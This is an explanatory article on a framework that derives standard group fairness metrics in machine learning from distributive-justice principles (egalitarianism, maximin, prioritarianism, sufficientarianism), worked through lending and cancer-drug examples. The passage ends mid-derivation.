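# Christoph Heitz and coauthors on distributive justice as the foundation of fair machine learning

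## Group fairness metrics, distributive justice and the 2022 paper

Group fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a decision system treats different social groups, for example how often a bank's software approves loans for women and for men. Machine learning researchers have proposed many of them, and the standard ones require some number to be equal in every group. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Loi and colleagues (2022) argue that the best-known metrics are special cases of one rule about how a decision system should distribute benefit and harm. They treat equality as only one of several principles of justice that such a rule can contain. Christoph Heitz of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences is one of the paper's four authors.

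### The standard metrics

A bank (the decision maker) must approve or reject each loan applicant (the decision subject) before it can know whether that person will repay. The decision D is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it rejects it. The outcome Y, which the bank would like to know, is 1 if the applicant is able to repay and 0 if not. The applicant's social group A is 0 or 1 when there are two groups. Typically a model trained on past borrowers estimates the probability that Y = 1, and in the simplest case the bank approves everyone whose estimated probability is above a cut-off. The definitions below also apply when a loan officer decides by hand.

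Five criteria dominate the literature:

- **Statistical parity**: the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group. P(D=1 | A=0) = P(D=1 | A=1).
- **Equality of opportunity**: among applicants who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group. P(D=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(D=1 | Y=1, A=1). This share is the true positive rate.
- **Equalized odds**: equality of opportunity holds, and the bank also approves the same share of those who would not repay (the false positive rate). The added condition is P(D=1 | Y=0, A=0) = P(D=1 | Y=0, A=1).
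- **Predictive parity**: among approved applicants, the same share repays in each group. P(Y=1 | D=1, A=0) = P(Y=1 | D=1, A=1). This share is the positive predictive value.
- **Sufficiency**: predictive parity holds, and among rejected applicants, too, the same share in each group would have repaid. The added condition is P(Y=1 | D=0, A=0) = P(Y=1 | D=0, A=1).

Statistical parity is the easiest to check, since an auditor needs only the decisions and the group memberships. The other four also involve Y, and a bank normally does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

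A lender generally can't satisfy all five metrics when the groups differ in their share of people with Y = 1. In an invented example, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The bank approves 90% of the repayers and 20% of the others in both groups, so equalized odds holds exactly. It approves 72 repayers and 4 non-repayers in group 0, and 45 repayers and 10 non-repayers in group 1. The approval rates are then 76% and 55%, which violates statistical parity. Of the approved applicants, about 95% repay in group 0 and 82% in group 1, which violates predictive parity. Of the rejected applicants, 8 of 24 would have repaid in group 0 and 5 of 45 in group 1, which violates the other half of sufficiency.

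Different numbers would mostly lead to the same conflicts. A group's approval rate is p·t + (1 − p)·f, or f + p·(t − f), where p is the group's share of Y = 1, t is its true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. If t and f are the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires, but p differs, the approval rates match only when t = f, meaning that the bank approves bad risks as readily as good ones. The share of approved applicants who repay is p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f), which rises with p unless t or f is 0. The share of rejected applicants who would have repaid also rises with p unless t or f is 1. Equalized odds and sufficiency can therefore hold together only if the bank approves exactly the people who repay or exactly those who don't. Statistical parity and sufficiency can never hold together when p differs. A group's p is the average of the repayment shares among its approved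 and rejected applicants, weighted by the fraction of the group in each category. Statistical parity makes the weights equal across groups and sufficiency makes the repayment shares equal, so p would have to be equal too.

Some of the weaker criteria can be met together. The bank in the example could satisfy equality of opportunity and predictive parity by keeping its true positive rate at 90% in both groups and having 90% of approved borrowers in each group repay. To do this, it would have to approve 40% of the non-repayers in group 0 but only 10% of those in group 1.

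In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) credits the impossibility theorems to a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan and a 2017 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova. The theorems don't settle which equality to give up, so somebody has to choose. Baumann describes this choice as a judgment about which inequalities are acceptable in a given context.

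### What a theory of distributive justice answers

Philosophers have written extensively about judgments of this kind. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) summarize distributive justice as concerning how a society allocates goods and burdens among its members when there is not enough of everything. A theory of distributive justice has to specify what people are distributing, among whom, and by what rule. For the bank, the thing distributed could be approvals, money, or the good that a loan does to a borrower's life. These are not equivalent, since a loan can ruin someone who cannot pay it back. The recipients could be all citizens, all applicants, or only the applicants who would repay.

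Egalitarianism answers the third question with equality. In the strict version that Kuppler and colleagues set out, an institution should distribute resources to minimize overall inequality between individuals. The argument is that people have equal moral worth, so nobody may impose a distribution that others have good reason to reject. Anyone who wants a larger share must therefore give the others a justification they could accept, and if none exists, only an equal split is legitimate. This leaves open what people should have equal amounts of, which the economist Amartya Sen asked in "Equality of What?", a lecture published in 1980.

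Each of the five criteria requires some form of equality between groups, and Baumann and colleagues call this egalitarianism. They use the word for equality between group averages, whereas a strict egalitarian compares persons. A bank that approves 60% of each group satisfies statistical parity, but a strict egalitarian would still see inequality between the people it approves and the people it rejects. Kuppler and colleagues therefore deny that statistical parity is strict egalitarianism. Baumann and colleagues defend the move from persons to groups by pointing out that theories of discrimination, unlike most theories of justice, are about socially salient groups.

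### Earlier attempts to connect the two

Before the 2022 paper, Heidari, Gummadi, Michele Loi and colleagues had derived several metrics from one moral principle in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018). That principle, the philosophical ideal of equal opportunity, is much broader than the metric of the same name. Economists who formalize it divide the causes of a person's position into "circumstance", for which nobody should hold the person accountable, and "effort", which covers everything that can justify inequality. Opportunity is equal when people with the same effort face the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

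To apply this to predictions, Heidari and her coauthors distinguish the utility a person actually gets from the utility that person should get based on effort alone. The difference is the person's advantage, which should be equal among people of equal effort. Each metric corresponds to an assumption about what people should get. Statistical parity assumes that everyone should get the same utility, while equalized odds assumes that the utility people should get depends on their true outcome Y. A lender who adopts equalized odds therefore treats all applicants with the same Y as equally accountable for it, including those who cannot repay because of where they were born.

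Sufficiency, which they call predictive value parity, requires a different version of the ideal, due to the economist John Roemer, who measures effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. In their example, job applicants Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the first version, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects because they have the same years of education, whereas on Roemer's version Alice should have the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first among applicants of their own gender. Sufficiency follows from Roemer's version only if one assumes that the prediction itself reflects what a person should get.

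Heidari and colleagues recommend no metric over the others. They want the moral assumption behind each to be visible, and they leave the line between circumstance and effort to be drawn democratically or by experts and stakeholders. Their experiment on a real dataset suggests that a metric whose assumptions did not fit the case could severely harm the welfare of the disadvantaged group. But every metric in their scheme still equalizes something, and a user whose case fits none of the assumptions has no standard metric to use.

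Kuppler and colleagues started from the main principles of distributive justice, including equality, desert, a sufficient minimum for everyone and priority for the worse-off, and looked for each in the existing metrics. They found two connections, both weak. Metrics that condition on Y or on the prediction apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of prediction errors. Kuppler and colleagues think this is misguided, since nobody deserves more errors than anyone else. Statistical parity expresses luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities due to bad luck are unjust, and is appropriate only where personal responsibility is what matters. They found none of the other principles in the metrics, and concluded that the field had "not taken full advantage of the rich and longstanding literature on distributive justice".

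Baumann and colleagues quote that complaint in their introduction and present their own framework as a response to it, but Kuppler and coauthors had a different response in mind. They thought computer scientists confuse two tasks, predicting Y and deciding what to do about it. In their view, the prediction should be as accurate as possible for everyone, and moral questions should be settled in the rule that turns predictions into allocations. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), a journal article that appeared four months after the preprint, applies "fair" and "unfair" only to the algorithm that makes the predictions, and "just" and "unjust" only to the rule for allocating the good. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay might be following a just rule, on the view that they deserve the loans, and still act unfairly because its model underestimates how likely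 women are to repay.

The framework of Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz partly follows this distinction. It evaluates decisions and their effects on people, regardless of how the decision maker reaches those decisions. But it defines group fairness as the just distribution of utility among the relevant groups, and so equates fairness with justice, which the article keeps separate.

### The authors and the paper's versions

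Heitz studies decision systems at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, particularly how predictions are turned into decisions. In *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), he and Joachim Baumann derived the standard group fairness metrics from a principle called fair equality of chances. In another 2022 paper, Baumann, Anikó Hannák and Heitz worked out which decision rules are best for a decision maker under predictive parity and under sufficiency. According to Baumann's summary, they found that the best rule under predictive parity sometimes selects the least promising people in one of the groups. For example, a bank could meet the criterion by lending to the applicants in that group who are least likely to repay.

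Baumann and Corinna Hertweck contributed equally to the 2022 paper, and both held positions at the University of Zurich and at Heitz's university. Hertweck had been first author of a 2021 paper with Heitz and Loi on when statistical parity is morally justified, and she led a companion preprint that covers the philosophical side of the framework at greater length. Loi, at the Polytechnic University of Milan, had been writing on the moral theory of these metrics since his work with Heidari.

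The preprint came out in June 2022 and reached its third version in May 2023. The mathematical core hardly changed, and each standard metric still follows from the framework under the same conditions. In the 2022 text, the question of who has an equal moral claim to the benefit is part of the definition of the groups, while the third version makes it a separate component, giving the framework four parts (utility, groups, claims and a principle of distribution). The third version also adds a simplified medical example and a much longer discussion of limitations, including that comparing group averages can hide unequal treatment within a group.

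In June 2023 the four authors presented a short paper at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in Winterthur. *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) condenses the preprint and its companion into a few pages. The four also showed the work at EAAMO 2023, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, as a poster that did not enter the proceedings. An extended version with the same title is a chapter of Baumann's dissertation, which the University of Zurich approved in June 2025 and which has been online as a preprint since that October. The extended version adds two case studies and recommends the framework to auditors who need to know the assumptions behind a company's claim to be fair.

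## How the standard metrics follow from equal expected utility

Baumann and colleagues derive the standard metrics by first specifying how much each decision helps or harms the people it affects, which social groups to compare, who has an equal moral claim to the benefit, and what counts as a just distribution. They then require two averages to be equal.

### The four components

A yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome can combine in four ways, and the utility matrix gives each combination a number. For the bank, w11 is the utility of an applicant who gets the loan and repays it, and w10 that of an applicant who gets it and defaults. An applicant whom the bank refuses has utility w01 if they would have repaid and w00 if they would not. The utility of any applicant is then

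U = w11·D·Y + w10·D·(1 − Y) + w01·(1 − D)·Y + w00·(1 − D)·(1 − Y)

Three of the four products are always zero, so the formula just picks out the right number for each applicant. Harms are negative.

The companion preprint *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines utility as what people have objective reasons to desire, and leaves experts and stakeholders to set the numbers. Utility covers only what someone gains or loses through the decision, not how well off they already are. In the preprint's lending example, a repaid loan is worth +10 to the applicant and a default −5. A refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid, because they have the trouble of applying elsewhere, and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. Adding a constant to all four numbers, or multiplying them all by the same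 factor, doesn't change whether groups have equal expected utility.

Hertweck and her coauthors require that group membership be a plausible cause, direct or indirect, of inequality in the outcome or the prediction. Race meets this requirement in a racist society and gender in a sexist one, as do combinations of the two. They use the requirement to answer two objections to group metrics. The first is that a bank can meet any such metric by changing which members of a group it approves, without treating any individual more fairly. The second is that a gap between averages may reflect a mere correlation with group membership. They offer their answer as a practical conjecture and admit that counterexamples remain. It seems stronger against the second objection, because an auditor can no longer pick arbitrary groups whose averages happen to match. But a bank can still swap approvals among women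 to get the average it needs.

The claim differentiator J sorts people by the strength of their moral claim, so that members of different groups are compared only with others who have the same J. Hertweck and colleagues don't say what grounds unequal claims in general. Need matters in some contexts, contribution or responsibility in others, and people disagree about which, so stakeholders have to choose J for each case. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) show how this choice can go wrong with an imagined example in which bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Women then repay more often than men with the same credit history, so a bank that uses credit history as J puts women at a disadvantage.

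The last component is the pattern of justice. The next section covers the alternatives to egalitarianism, which requires

E(U | J=j, A=0) = E(U | J=j, A=1)

Here E is the expected, or average, utility. The condition must hold only for the values j that matter morally. It is weaker than the principle of Heidari and colleagues, who required the whole distribution of utility, not just its average, to match among people of equal effort.

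### The derivations

For statistical parity, assume that everyone has the same claim, so there is no J, and that utility depends only on the decision. Then w11 and w10 are the same number, say w1, and w01 and w00 are the same number, say w0. Assume also that these numbers are the same for both groups. The utility formula shrinks to

U = w0 + (w1 − w0)·D

The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the average utility in group a is

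E(U | A=a) = w0 + (w1 − w0)·P(D=1 | A=a)

Egalitarianism requires this to be equal for the two groups:

w0 + (w1 − w0)·P(D=1 | A=0) = w0 + (w1 − w0)·P(D=1 | A=1)

Subtracting w0 from both sides and dividing by w1 − w0 gives P(D=1 | A=0) = P(D=1 | A=1), which is statistical parity. The steps are reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent as long as w1 ≠ w0. If approval and refusal were worth the same, average utilities would be equal whatever the bank did. When the conditions are violated, the gap in average utility is the gap in approval rates multiplied by |w1 − w0|.

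For equality of opportunity, set J = Y and consider only j = 1, the applicants who would repay. The terms with 1 − Y vanish and leave U = w01 + (w11 − w01)·D. The average for group a is

E(U | Y=1, A=a) = w01 + (w11 − w01)·P(D=1 | Y=1, A=a)

Equal averages now mean equal true positive rates, provided that w11 ≠ w01. The two numbers for people who would default can be anything.

For predictive parity, set J = D and consider only j = 1, the approved applicants. This time the decision is fixed and the outcome varies, so U = w10 + (w11 − w10)·Y and

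E(U | D=1, A=a) = w10 + (w11 − w10)·P(Y=1 | D=1, A=a)

If w11 ≠ w10, equal averages mean that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group.

Equalized odds and sufficiency each add the case j = 0. For equalized odds, average utility among people who would default is w00 + (w10 − w00)·P(D=1 | Y=0, A=a), so equal averages require equal false positive rates. For sufficiency, average utility among refused applicants is w00 + (w01 − w00)·P(Y=1 | D=0, A=a), so equal averages require the share who would have repaid to be the same in each group.

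| Criterion | J | Values that count | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | none | everyone | w11 = w10, w01 = w00, w11 ≠ w01 |
| Equality of opportunity | Y | 1 | w11 ≠ w01 |
| Equalized odds | Y | 0 and 1 | w11 ≠ w01, w10 ≠ w00 |
| Predictive parity | D | 1 | w11 ≠ w10 |
| Sufficiency | D | 0 and 1 | w11 ≠ w10, w01 ≠ w00 |

In every row, the standard metric follows only if the weights that enter the comparison are also the same for both groups. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a repayer in group 0 and 2 to a repayer in group 1, with refusals worth 0. If the bank approves 80% of repayers in each group, their average utilities are 0.8 and 1.6. To equalize utility, it would have to approve only 40% of the repayers in group 1. Baumann and colleagues allow weights that differ by group, and cite Amartya Sen's point that the same resource can do more for some people than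 for others.

The conditions also require only that w11 and w01 differ, so either decision could be the better one. Equality of opportunity would still follow if every loan harmed the person who received it.

### A loan example

Take 100 applicants in each group, with a repaid loan worth +1, a default −1 and any refusal 0:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 40 | 20 | +1 |
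| Approved, defaults | 10 | 15 | −1 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Equalized odds holds because the bank approves 80% of those who would repay (40 of 50 in group 0 and 20 of 25 in group 1) and 20% of those who would default (10 of 50 and 15 of 75). Statistical parity fails because the bank approves 50% of group 0 and 35% of group 1. Sufficiency also fails. Among approved applicants, 80% repay in group 0 and 57% in group 1. Among refused applicants, 20% would have repaid in group 0 and 8% in group 1.

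The average utility is (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30 in group 0 and (20 − 15)/100 = 0.05 in group 1. Repayers average 0.8 in both groups and defaulters −0.2, so the whole gap arises because half of group 0 would repay but only a quarter of group 1 would. Whether the gap is unjust depends on J. If the ability to repay justifies a better result, the bank has nothing to correct. If it doesn't, perhaps because past discrimination kept incomes in group 1 low, a bank that satisfies equalized odds still leaves group 1 with a sixth of group 0's average utility.

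With J = D, the approved applicants average 0.60 and 0.14 in the two groups, so their expected utilities are unequal. The refused applicants average 0 in both groups, even though 20% of them would have repaid in one group and 8% in the other, because every refusal is scored 0. This scoring makes w01 equal to w00, while the table of conditions requires them to differ for sufficiency. With these scores, equal utility among people given the same decision amounts to predictive parity alone. In the companion preprint's scores, w01 and w00 do differ, and the refused applicants average −0.20 and −0.08.

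### What a bank assumes with equality of opportunity

If the bank adopts equality of opportunity for women and men, then according to Baumann and colleagues it assumes that a loan benefits all repayers equally. It also assumes that only people who would repay have a claim, so it can ignore what happens to defaulters. And it insists on equal approval rates among repayers even if this is worse for both women and men. They think each assumption is open to dispute.

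Leaving out the defaulters might be justified because they have no claim, or because they have one but a loan makes no difference to them, so there is nothing to distribute. Baumann and Heitz describe the second case in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* and concede that equality of opportunity is the wrong metric if loans harm defaulters and fairness covers that harm. In the companion preprint's lending example, a borrower who defaults loses 5 points, but the imagined stakeholders decide that only repayers have a claim, so the −5 never enters the fairness score. The bank could push many more women than men into default without changing that score, as long as its treatment of repayers stayed the same.

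Using J = Y also relies on the records of who repays. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) points out that if the data come from discriminatory decisions, fairness relative to those data does not imply fairness relative to true creditworthiness. The proofs treat Y as a given fact about each applicant, so they don't account for this problem.

The propositions show that certain moral premises lead to a certain metric. They don't show that the premises are true or that everyone who uses the metric holds them, so the framework is better for working out what would justify a metric than for finding out what its users believe. A bank could demand equality of opportunity to comply with a regulator, or for a different moral reason, although Baumann and colleagues write as if any bank that demands it thereby accepts the premises.

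### Sufficiency and claims that depend on the decision

Sufficiency is the hardest case to justify in this way. With J = D, the bank's own decision determines how strong a moral claim each applicant has. If the bank refuses a woman who would have repaid, the refusal puts her among the refused applicants and so changes her claim, even though the refusal may be exactly what she is complaining about. Need, responsibility and contribution, by contrast, are features she had before the bank decided anything.

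Baumann and Heitz state explicitly that sufficiency is appropriate if Y itself produces a benefit and everyone given the same decision equally deserves it. Their loan and bail examples both use J = Y. The pairing of sufficiency with J = D already appears in a conference poster by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, *Fair equality of chances*. Their later article, *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2024), presents the underlying principle as a way to judge decisions from the standpoint of "antecedently specified" views about justice. This is hard to reconcile with J = D, under which a person's claim arises only when the bank decides.

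Utility is also an odd thing to distribute here, because among approved applicants it varies only with repayment (Y), which the bank doesn't hand out. The bank can change their average utility only by changing whom it approves. In the loan example, it could reach predictive parity by making group 0 worse off, turning away 20 more of its repayers and approving 5 more of its defaulters. Each group would then have 35 approved applicants, of whom 20 repay. But the bank would refuse 30 of the 50 repayers in group 0 and only 5 of the 25 in group 1. If every refusal scores 0, the groups have equal average utility among both the approved and the refused, so the egalitarian condition with J = D holds completely. If wrongly refused repayers scored below 0 instead, comparing the refused applicants across groups would show that group 0's repayers are treated worse.

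A profit-seeking bank might do something similar. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) simulated a lender that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, and so would normally approve anyone with a repayment probability above 30%. In one of their populations, the group that repays more often was a tenth the size of the other. This size difference made lending to the smaller group's least promising applicants, as described earlier, the most profitable way to satisfy predictive parity, because raising the standard for the larger group would have cost more. Baumann and coauthors also prove that under full sufficiency the best rule, where one exists, passes over some applicants in favor of less promising ones in every group but one. For example, it might flip a coin for each applicant above a threshold. Setting J = D hides this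 unfairness because it counts everyone the bank approves as equally deserving.

Others doubt sufficiency for independent reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) describes a dropout predictor, used on 100 male and 80 female students, that satisfies sufficiency but is still "clearly not fair".

The best reason to check sufficiency may be its value as evidence. Hertweck and Heitz note that equal repayment rates among approved women and men might count as proof that the decisions are free of systematic bias. That would give an auditor a reason to check the rates, but it doesn't make equal rates a just distribution of anything.

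### Calibration as a requirement of fairness

Loi and Heitz, two of the framework's authors, defended a relative of sufficiency in a way that avoids J = D. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), they ask when it is unfair to violate between-group calibration. This condition requires that among people with the same score, the same share has Y = 1 in each group. For a score with only two values, it is the same as sufficiency. By unfairness they mean wrongful discrimination, in a sense taken from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. In the cases they discuss, the crucial question is whether many acts of the same type leave one socially salient group worse off than another.

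In their first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommender. A film they like is worth +1, one they dislike −1, and not watching 0, so each should watch when the chance of liking the film is above 50%. The scores match the true chances for women but not for men. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann averages 0.25 per recommendation, the most any rule can achieve. Bob does worse whenever his score and his true chance fall on opposite sides of 50%. Equal error rates would not fix this, because the errors could be worse for men. Men might be wrongly recommended films they have a 10% chance of liking, with an expected loss of 0.8, while women are wrongly recommended films they have a 40% chance of liking, with an expected loss of 0.2. Fairness here therefore requires calibration.

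In the second case, a judge decides about parole, and the only harm that counts is detaining someone who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not reoffend face the same risk of detention, Loi and Heitz conclude that neither group is worse off. With imperfect predictions and different reoffending rates, equal error rates make the labels "high risk" and "low risk" uncalibrated, but nobody suffers discrimination. A critic could object that the probabilities behind the labels may still be calibrated, but Loi and Heitz answer that the label, not the probability, affects the prisoner.

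In the judge's case, Loi and Heitz average the harm over people who would not reoffend, a choice that the 2022 framework would express as J = Y. They acknowledge in a footnote that one could average it over all defendants instead. This choice can change whether two groups count as equally harmed. In the loan example, the bank wrongly refuses 20% of repayers in each group, but the refused repayers are 10% of all applicants in group 0 and only 5% in group 1. Loi and Heitz prove in an appendix that equalizing the average harm across all defendants doesn't require calibration either.

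Neither case assumes that people with the same score have equal claims. Calibration matters for the film recommender because Ann and Bob act on the scores, so bad scores lower men's utility overall. Loan applicants don't usually act on the bank's score, so the argument gives little support to sufficiency in lending. Loi and Heitz suggest that decisions about other people leave more options open. They also warn that violating calibration might be unfair in some other sense, or wrong for reasons unrelated to fairness.

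No published reply seems to address this argument directly. The closest is Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which cites it in a footnote but argues against a more common defense, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu's objection is that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that, among applicants with a certain score, 80% of the women and 80% of the men repay, but 90% of the older applicants and 70% of the younger ones do. Even if the scores are calibrated by sex, the bank doesn't know whether to put a young woman's chance of repaying at 80% or 70%. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Loi and Heitz can still say that men as a group do worse with the film recommender, which is enough for discrimination by their definition, but they can't say that Bob in particular got worse scores than Ann.

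Hu extends the objection to every attempt to get from group statistics to fairness for individuals, which would include the metrics with J = Y. Loi himself makes a related point with Castro in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*. The philosopher Sune Holm had read a class of group metrics as applications of John Broome's principle of fairness, and Castro and Loi argue that this reading fails because the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals. Baumann and colleagues cite Holm's paper for an idea similar to the claim differentiator. Their framework has the same gap, since it starts from individuals with equal claims but equalizes only group averages.

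## Fairness measured by consequences and by principles other than equality

Baumann and colleagues raise three objections to the standard metrics. The objection with the longest history in philosophy is leveling down. A decision maker can reach equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anybody. Sometimes equality requires a loss for every group, and Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed in 2020 that enforcing equality on a classifier can have this effect. An egalitarian might answer that the decision maker should collect better data instead of harming anyone. Baumann and colleagues reply that better data would still reflect an unequal society, so equality could still make some group worse off.

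Leveling down is also a risk in practice. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce disparities in who sees certain ads, such as those for housing. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the company could satisfy the settlement's metrics by leveling down, because the metrics allow the total number of people reached to fall. Meta's system reduced the disparities that the metrics measure, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

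Baumann and colleagues also object that the standard metrics count decisions and ignore their effects. Statistical parity treats a loan as equally good for everyone, including people it will push into debt. Finally, they object that the list of metrics is too short, so none may fit a given case. Earlier frameworks helped people choose a metric, but only from the same list. Two of them, one by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari and one by Baumann and Heitz, equated utility with either D or Y, and both always required equality.

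The utility matrix addresses the complaint about effects, and the choice of a pattern of justice is meant to address leveling down. Neither idea was new. Natalia Martinez and coauthors, for example, had already proposed minimizing the highest error rate among the groups. Baumann and colleagues present only the combination as their contribution.

### Three alternatives to equality

For two groups, the framework turns three other principles into conditions on average utility:

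- **Maximin**: the decision maker chooses the rule that makes the lower of the two averages, E(U | A=0) and E(U | A=1), as high as possible. John Rawls defended a version of this as the "difference principle".
- **Prioritarianism**: the decision maker maximizes k·E(U)worse-off + E(U)better-off, where k is greater than 1. As k grows without limit, this becomes maximin.
- **Sufficientarianism**: every group's average reaches a minimum t, so E(U | J=j, A=a) ≥ t for all a.

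Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example could choose among Rule A, which it already uses, and two invented rules.

| Rule | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Lower average | 2 × lower + higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Egalitarianism favors C, which makes group 0 much worse off and group 1 no better off. Maximin favors B. Prioritarianism favors A when k = 2 and B when k is above 3. Sufficientarianism allows only B if the minimum is 0.10 and all three options if it is 0.05.

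The alternatives don't protect equally well against leveling down. If B were unavailable, maximin would rank A and C equally, because group 1 gets 0.05 either way. Sufficientarianism would also permit C if the minimum were low enough. Only prioritarianism always rejects a change that makes one group worse off and the other no better off.

As another remedy, Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equal averages, subject to a condition based on what each group would get without any fairness requirement. As printed, the condition is that no group may be "better off" than it would be without the requirement. They must mean "worse off", since they say the condition rules out leveling down. The same error appears in the dissertation.

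"Worse-off" refers to the group that gains less from the decisions, which need not be the group that is poorer or less powerful in general. The preprint describes the prioritarian formula as a sum "across all people", but the formula adds one average per group regardless of size. If one group is a tenth of the population, each of its members counts nine times as much as a member of the other group, even before k is applied. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi later objected to applying these patterns to group averages at all, and in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) they compare the share of each group that reaches the minimum.

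### The cancer drug

The preprint's example is a hospital with an expensive new cancer drug. Y = 1 means a patient would have no serious side effects. The unit of harm is the disability-adjusted life year, where −1 is the loss of one year in full health. A treated patient scores 0 without side effects and −0.8 with them, and an untreated patient scores −0.4. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p can expect −0.8·(1 − p) from treatment, which is better than −0.4 only if p is above 0.5.

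Minority patients tend to have a lower p because the researchers did not recruit a representative sample for the clinical trials. The hospital treats everyone with p above 0.5, so it treats a smaller share of minority patients. Someone using the existing guides to fairness metrics might recommend statistical parity, on the grounds that the risk of side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of treatment.

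The preprint gives no distribution of p, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Each group has three equally large subgroups, with p = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in the minority and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the majority.

| Rule | Minority treated | Majority treated | Minority average | Majority average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if p > 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.373 | −0.293 |
| Also treat minority patients with p = 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −0.400 | −0.293 |
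| Treat the half of each group with the highest p | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.387 | −0.307 |
| Stop treating majority patients with p = 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.373 | −0.373 |

If the hospital reaches parity by treating more minority patients, the minority group's average falls from −0.373 to −0.400, the same as if it treated none of them. The extra patients have p = 0.4 and can expect −0.48 from the drug. If the hospital instead treats half of each group, both groups are worse off.

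These losses occur because statistical parity counts the drug as a benefit to everyone who gets it. Correct utilities would reveal the harm, but they would not make equality a good aim. In the last row, the hospital equalizes the two groups' average utility by refusing the drug to the patients who would gain most from it. The minority gains nothing, and no rule could have helped it, because the hospital was already treating exactly those minority patients who benefit.

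Baumann and colleagues choose maximin for this case as a reasonable principle where people want to avoid the worst risks. But the hospital's cutoff is 0.5, which is also the point where treatment starts to help the patient, so its unconstrained rule already satisfies maximin. The example therefore shows only that maximin would not force the hospital into a harmful change. Maximin could improve outcomes only if the hospital's interests differed from the patients'. If costs led the hospital to treat only patients with p above 0.7, for example, no minority patient would get the drug. Maximin would then require it to treat those with p = 0.6, which would raise the minority's average from −0.400 to −0.373.

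### The case studies in the dissertation

In the extended version in Baumann's dissertation, the drug no longer cures cancer. All the patients are expected to die within a year, and the drug makes that year better unless side effects make it worse. This fits the scores more closely, since they cover a single year and a cure would be worth much more. The extended version also claims only that statistical parity "could" make both groups worse off, whereas the preprint had "would likely".

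The second case study uses real data, the German credit dataset, and the bank's interests do conflict with its applicants'. The bank earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it can expect to profit only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above about 91%. For the applicants, the study reuses the companion preprint's utility scores, which are 10 for a repayer who gets a loan and −1 for a repayer who doesn't. The imagined stakeholders again count only repayers, but this time they choose maximin, so the fairness score is the lower of the average utilities of female and male repayers.

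Baumann and coauthors tried about 160,000 pairs of cutoffs for women and men and kept those where neither profit nor fairness could improve without reducing the other. This left 35 options, numbered 0 to 34. Option 0 gives the bank the most profit and leaves women with less than men. Option 34 gives every repayer a loan, so both groups average 10, but it loses money, as most of the options do. They suggest options 3 to 5 as sensible compromises, because these are still profitable and moving to option 2 would reduce fairness a lot and add little profit. They give no principle for choosing among the options.

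The scores matter less than they appear to, because a group's average is 11 times its true positive rate, minus 1, so maximin means raising the lower of the two true positive rates. Since defaulters don't count, a bank that approved every applicant would get a perfect score, and only the effect on its profits stops it from doing so.

### The best trade-offs and reversed cutoffs

The lending study assumed that the best rules are cutoffs on the chance of repayment, and left the proof for maximin to future work. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, supply a proof that covers maximin and many other fairness scores. They consider every possible decision rule, including random ones and ones that use group membership. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule improves either the decision maker's utility or fairness without worsening the other. They prove that every Pareto-optimal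 rule applies a cutoff to P(Y=1) separately in each group, though sometimes the rule accepts the people below the cutoff rather than those above it.

The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose a bank approves applicants in a group by a rule other than a single cutoff. Wilms and Heitz show that the bank can always change its decisions at two levels of P(Y=1) so that it is better off and the group's average utility stays the same. The fairness score depends only on the group averages, so it doesn't change either, and the original rule cannot have been Pareto-optimal.

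Whether a reversed cutoff can occur depends on what acceptance does to people. When everyone has the same claim, a person with P(Y=1) = p expects to gain

p·(w11 − w01) + (1 − p)·(w10 − w00)

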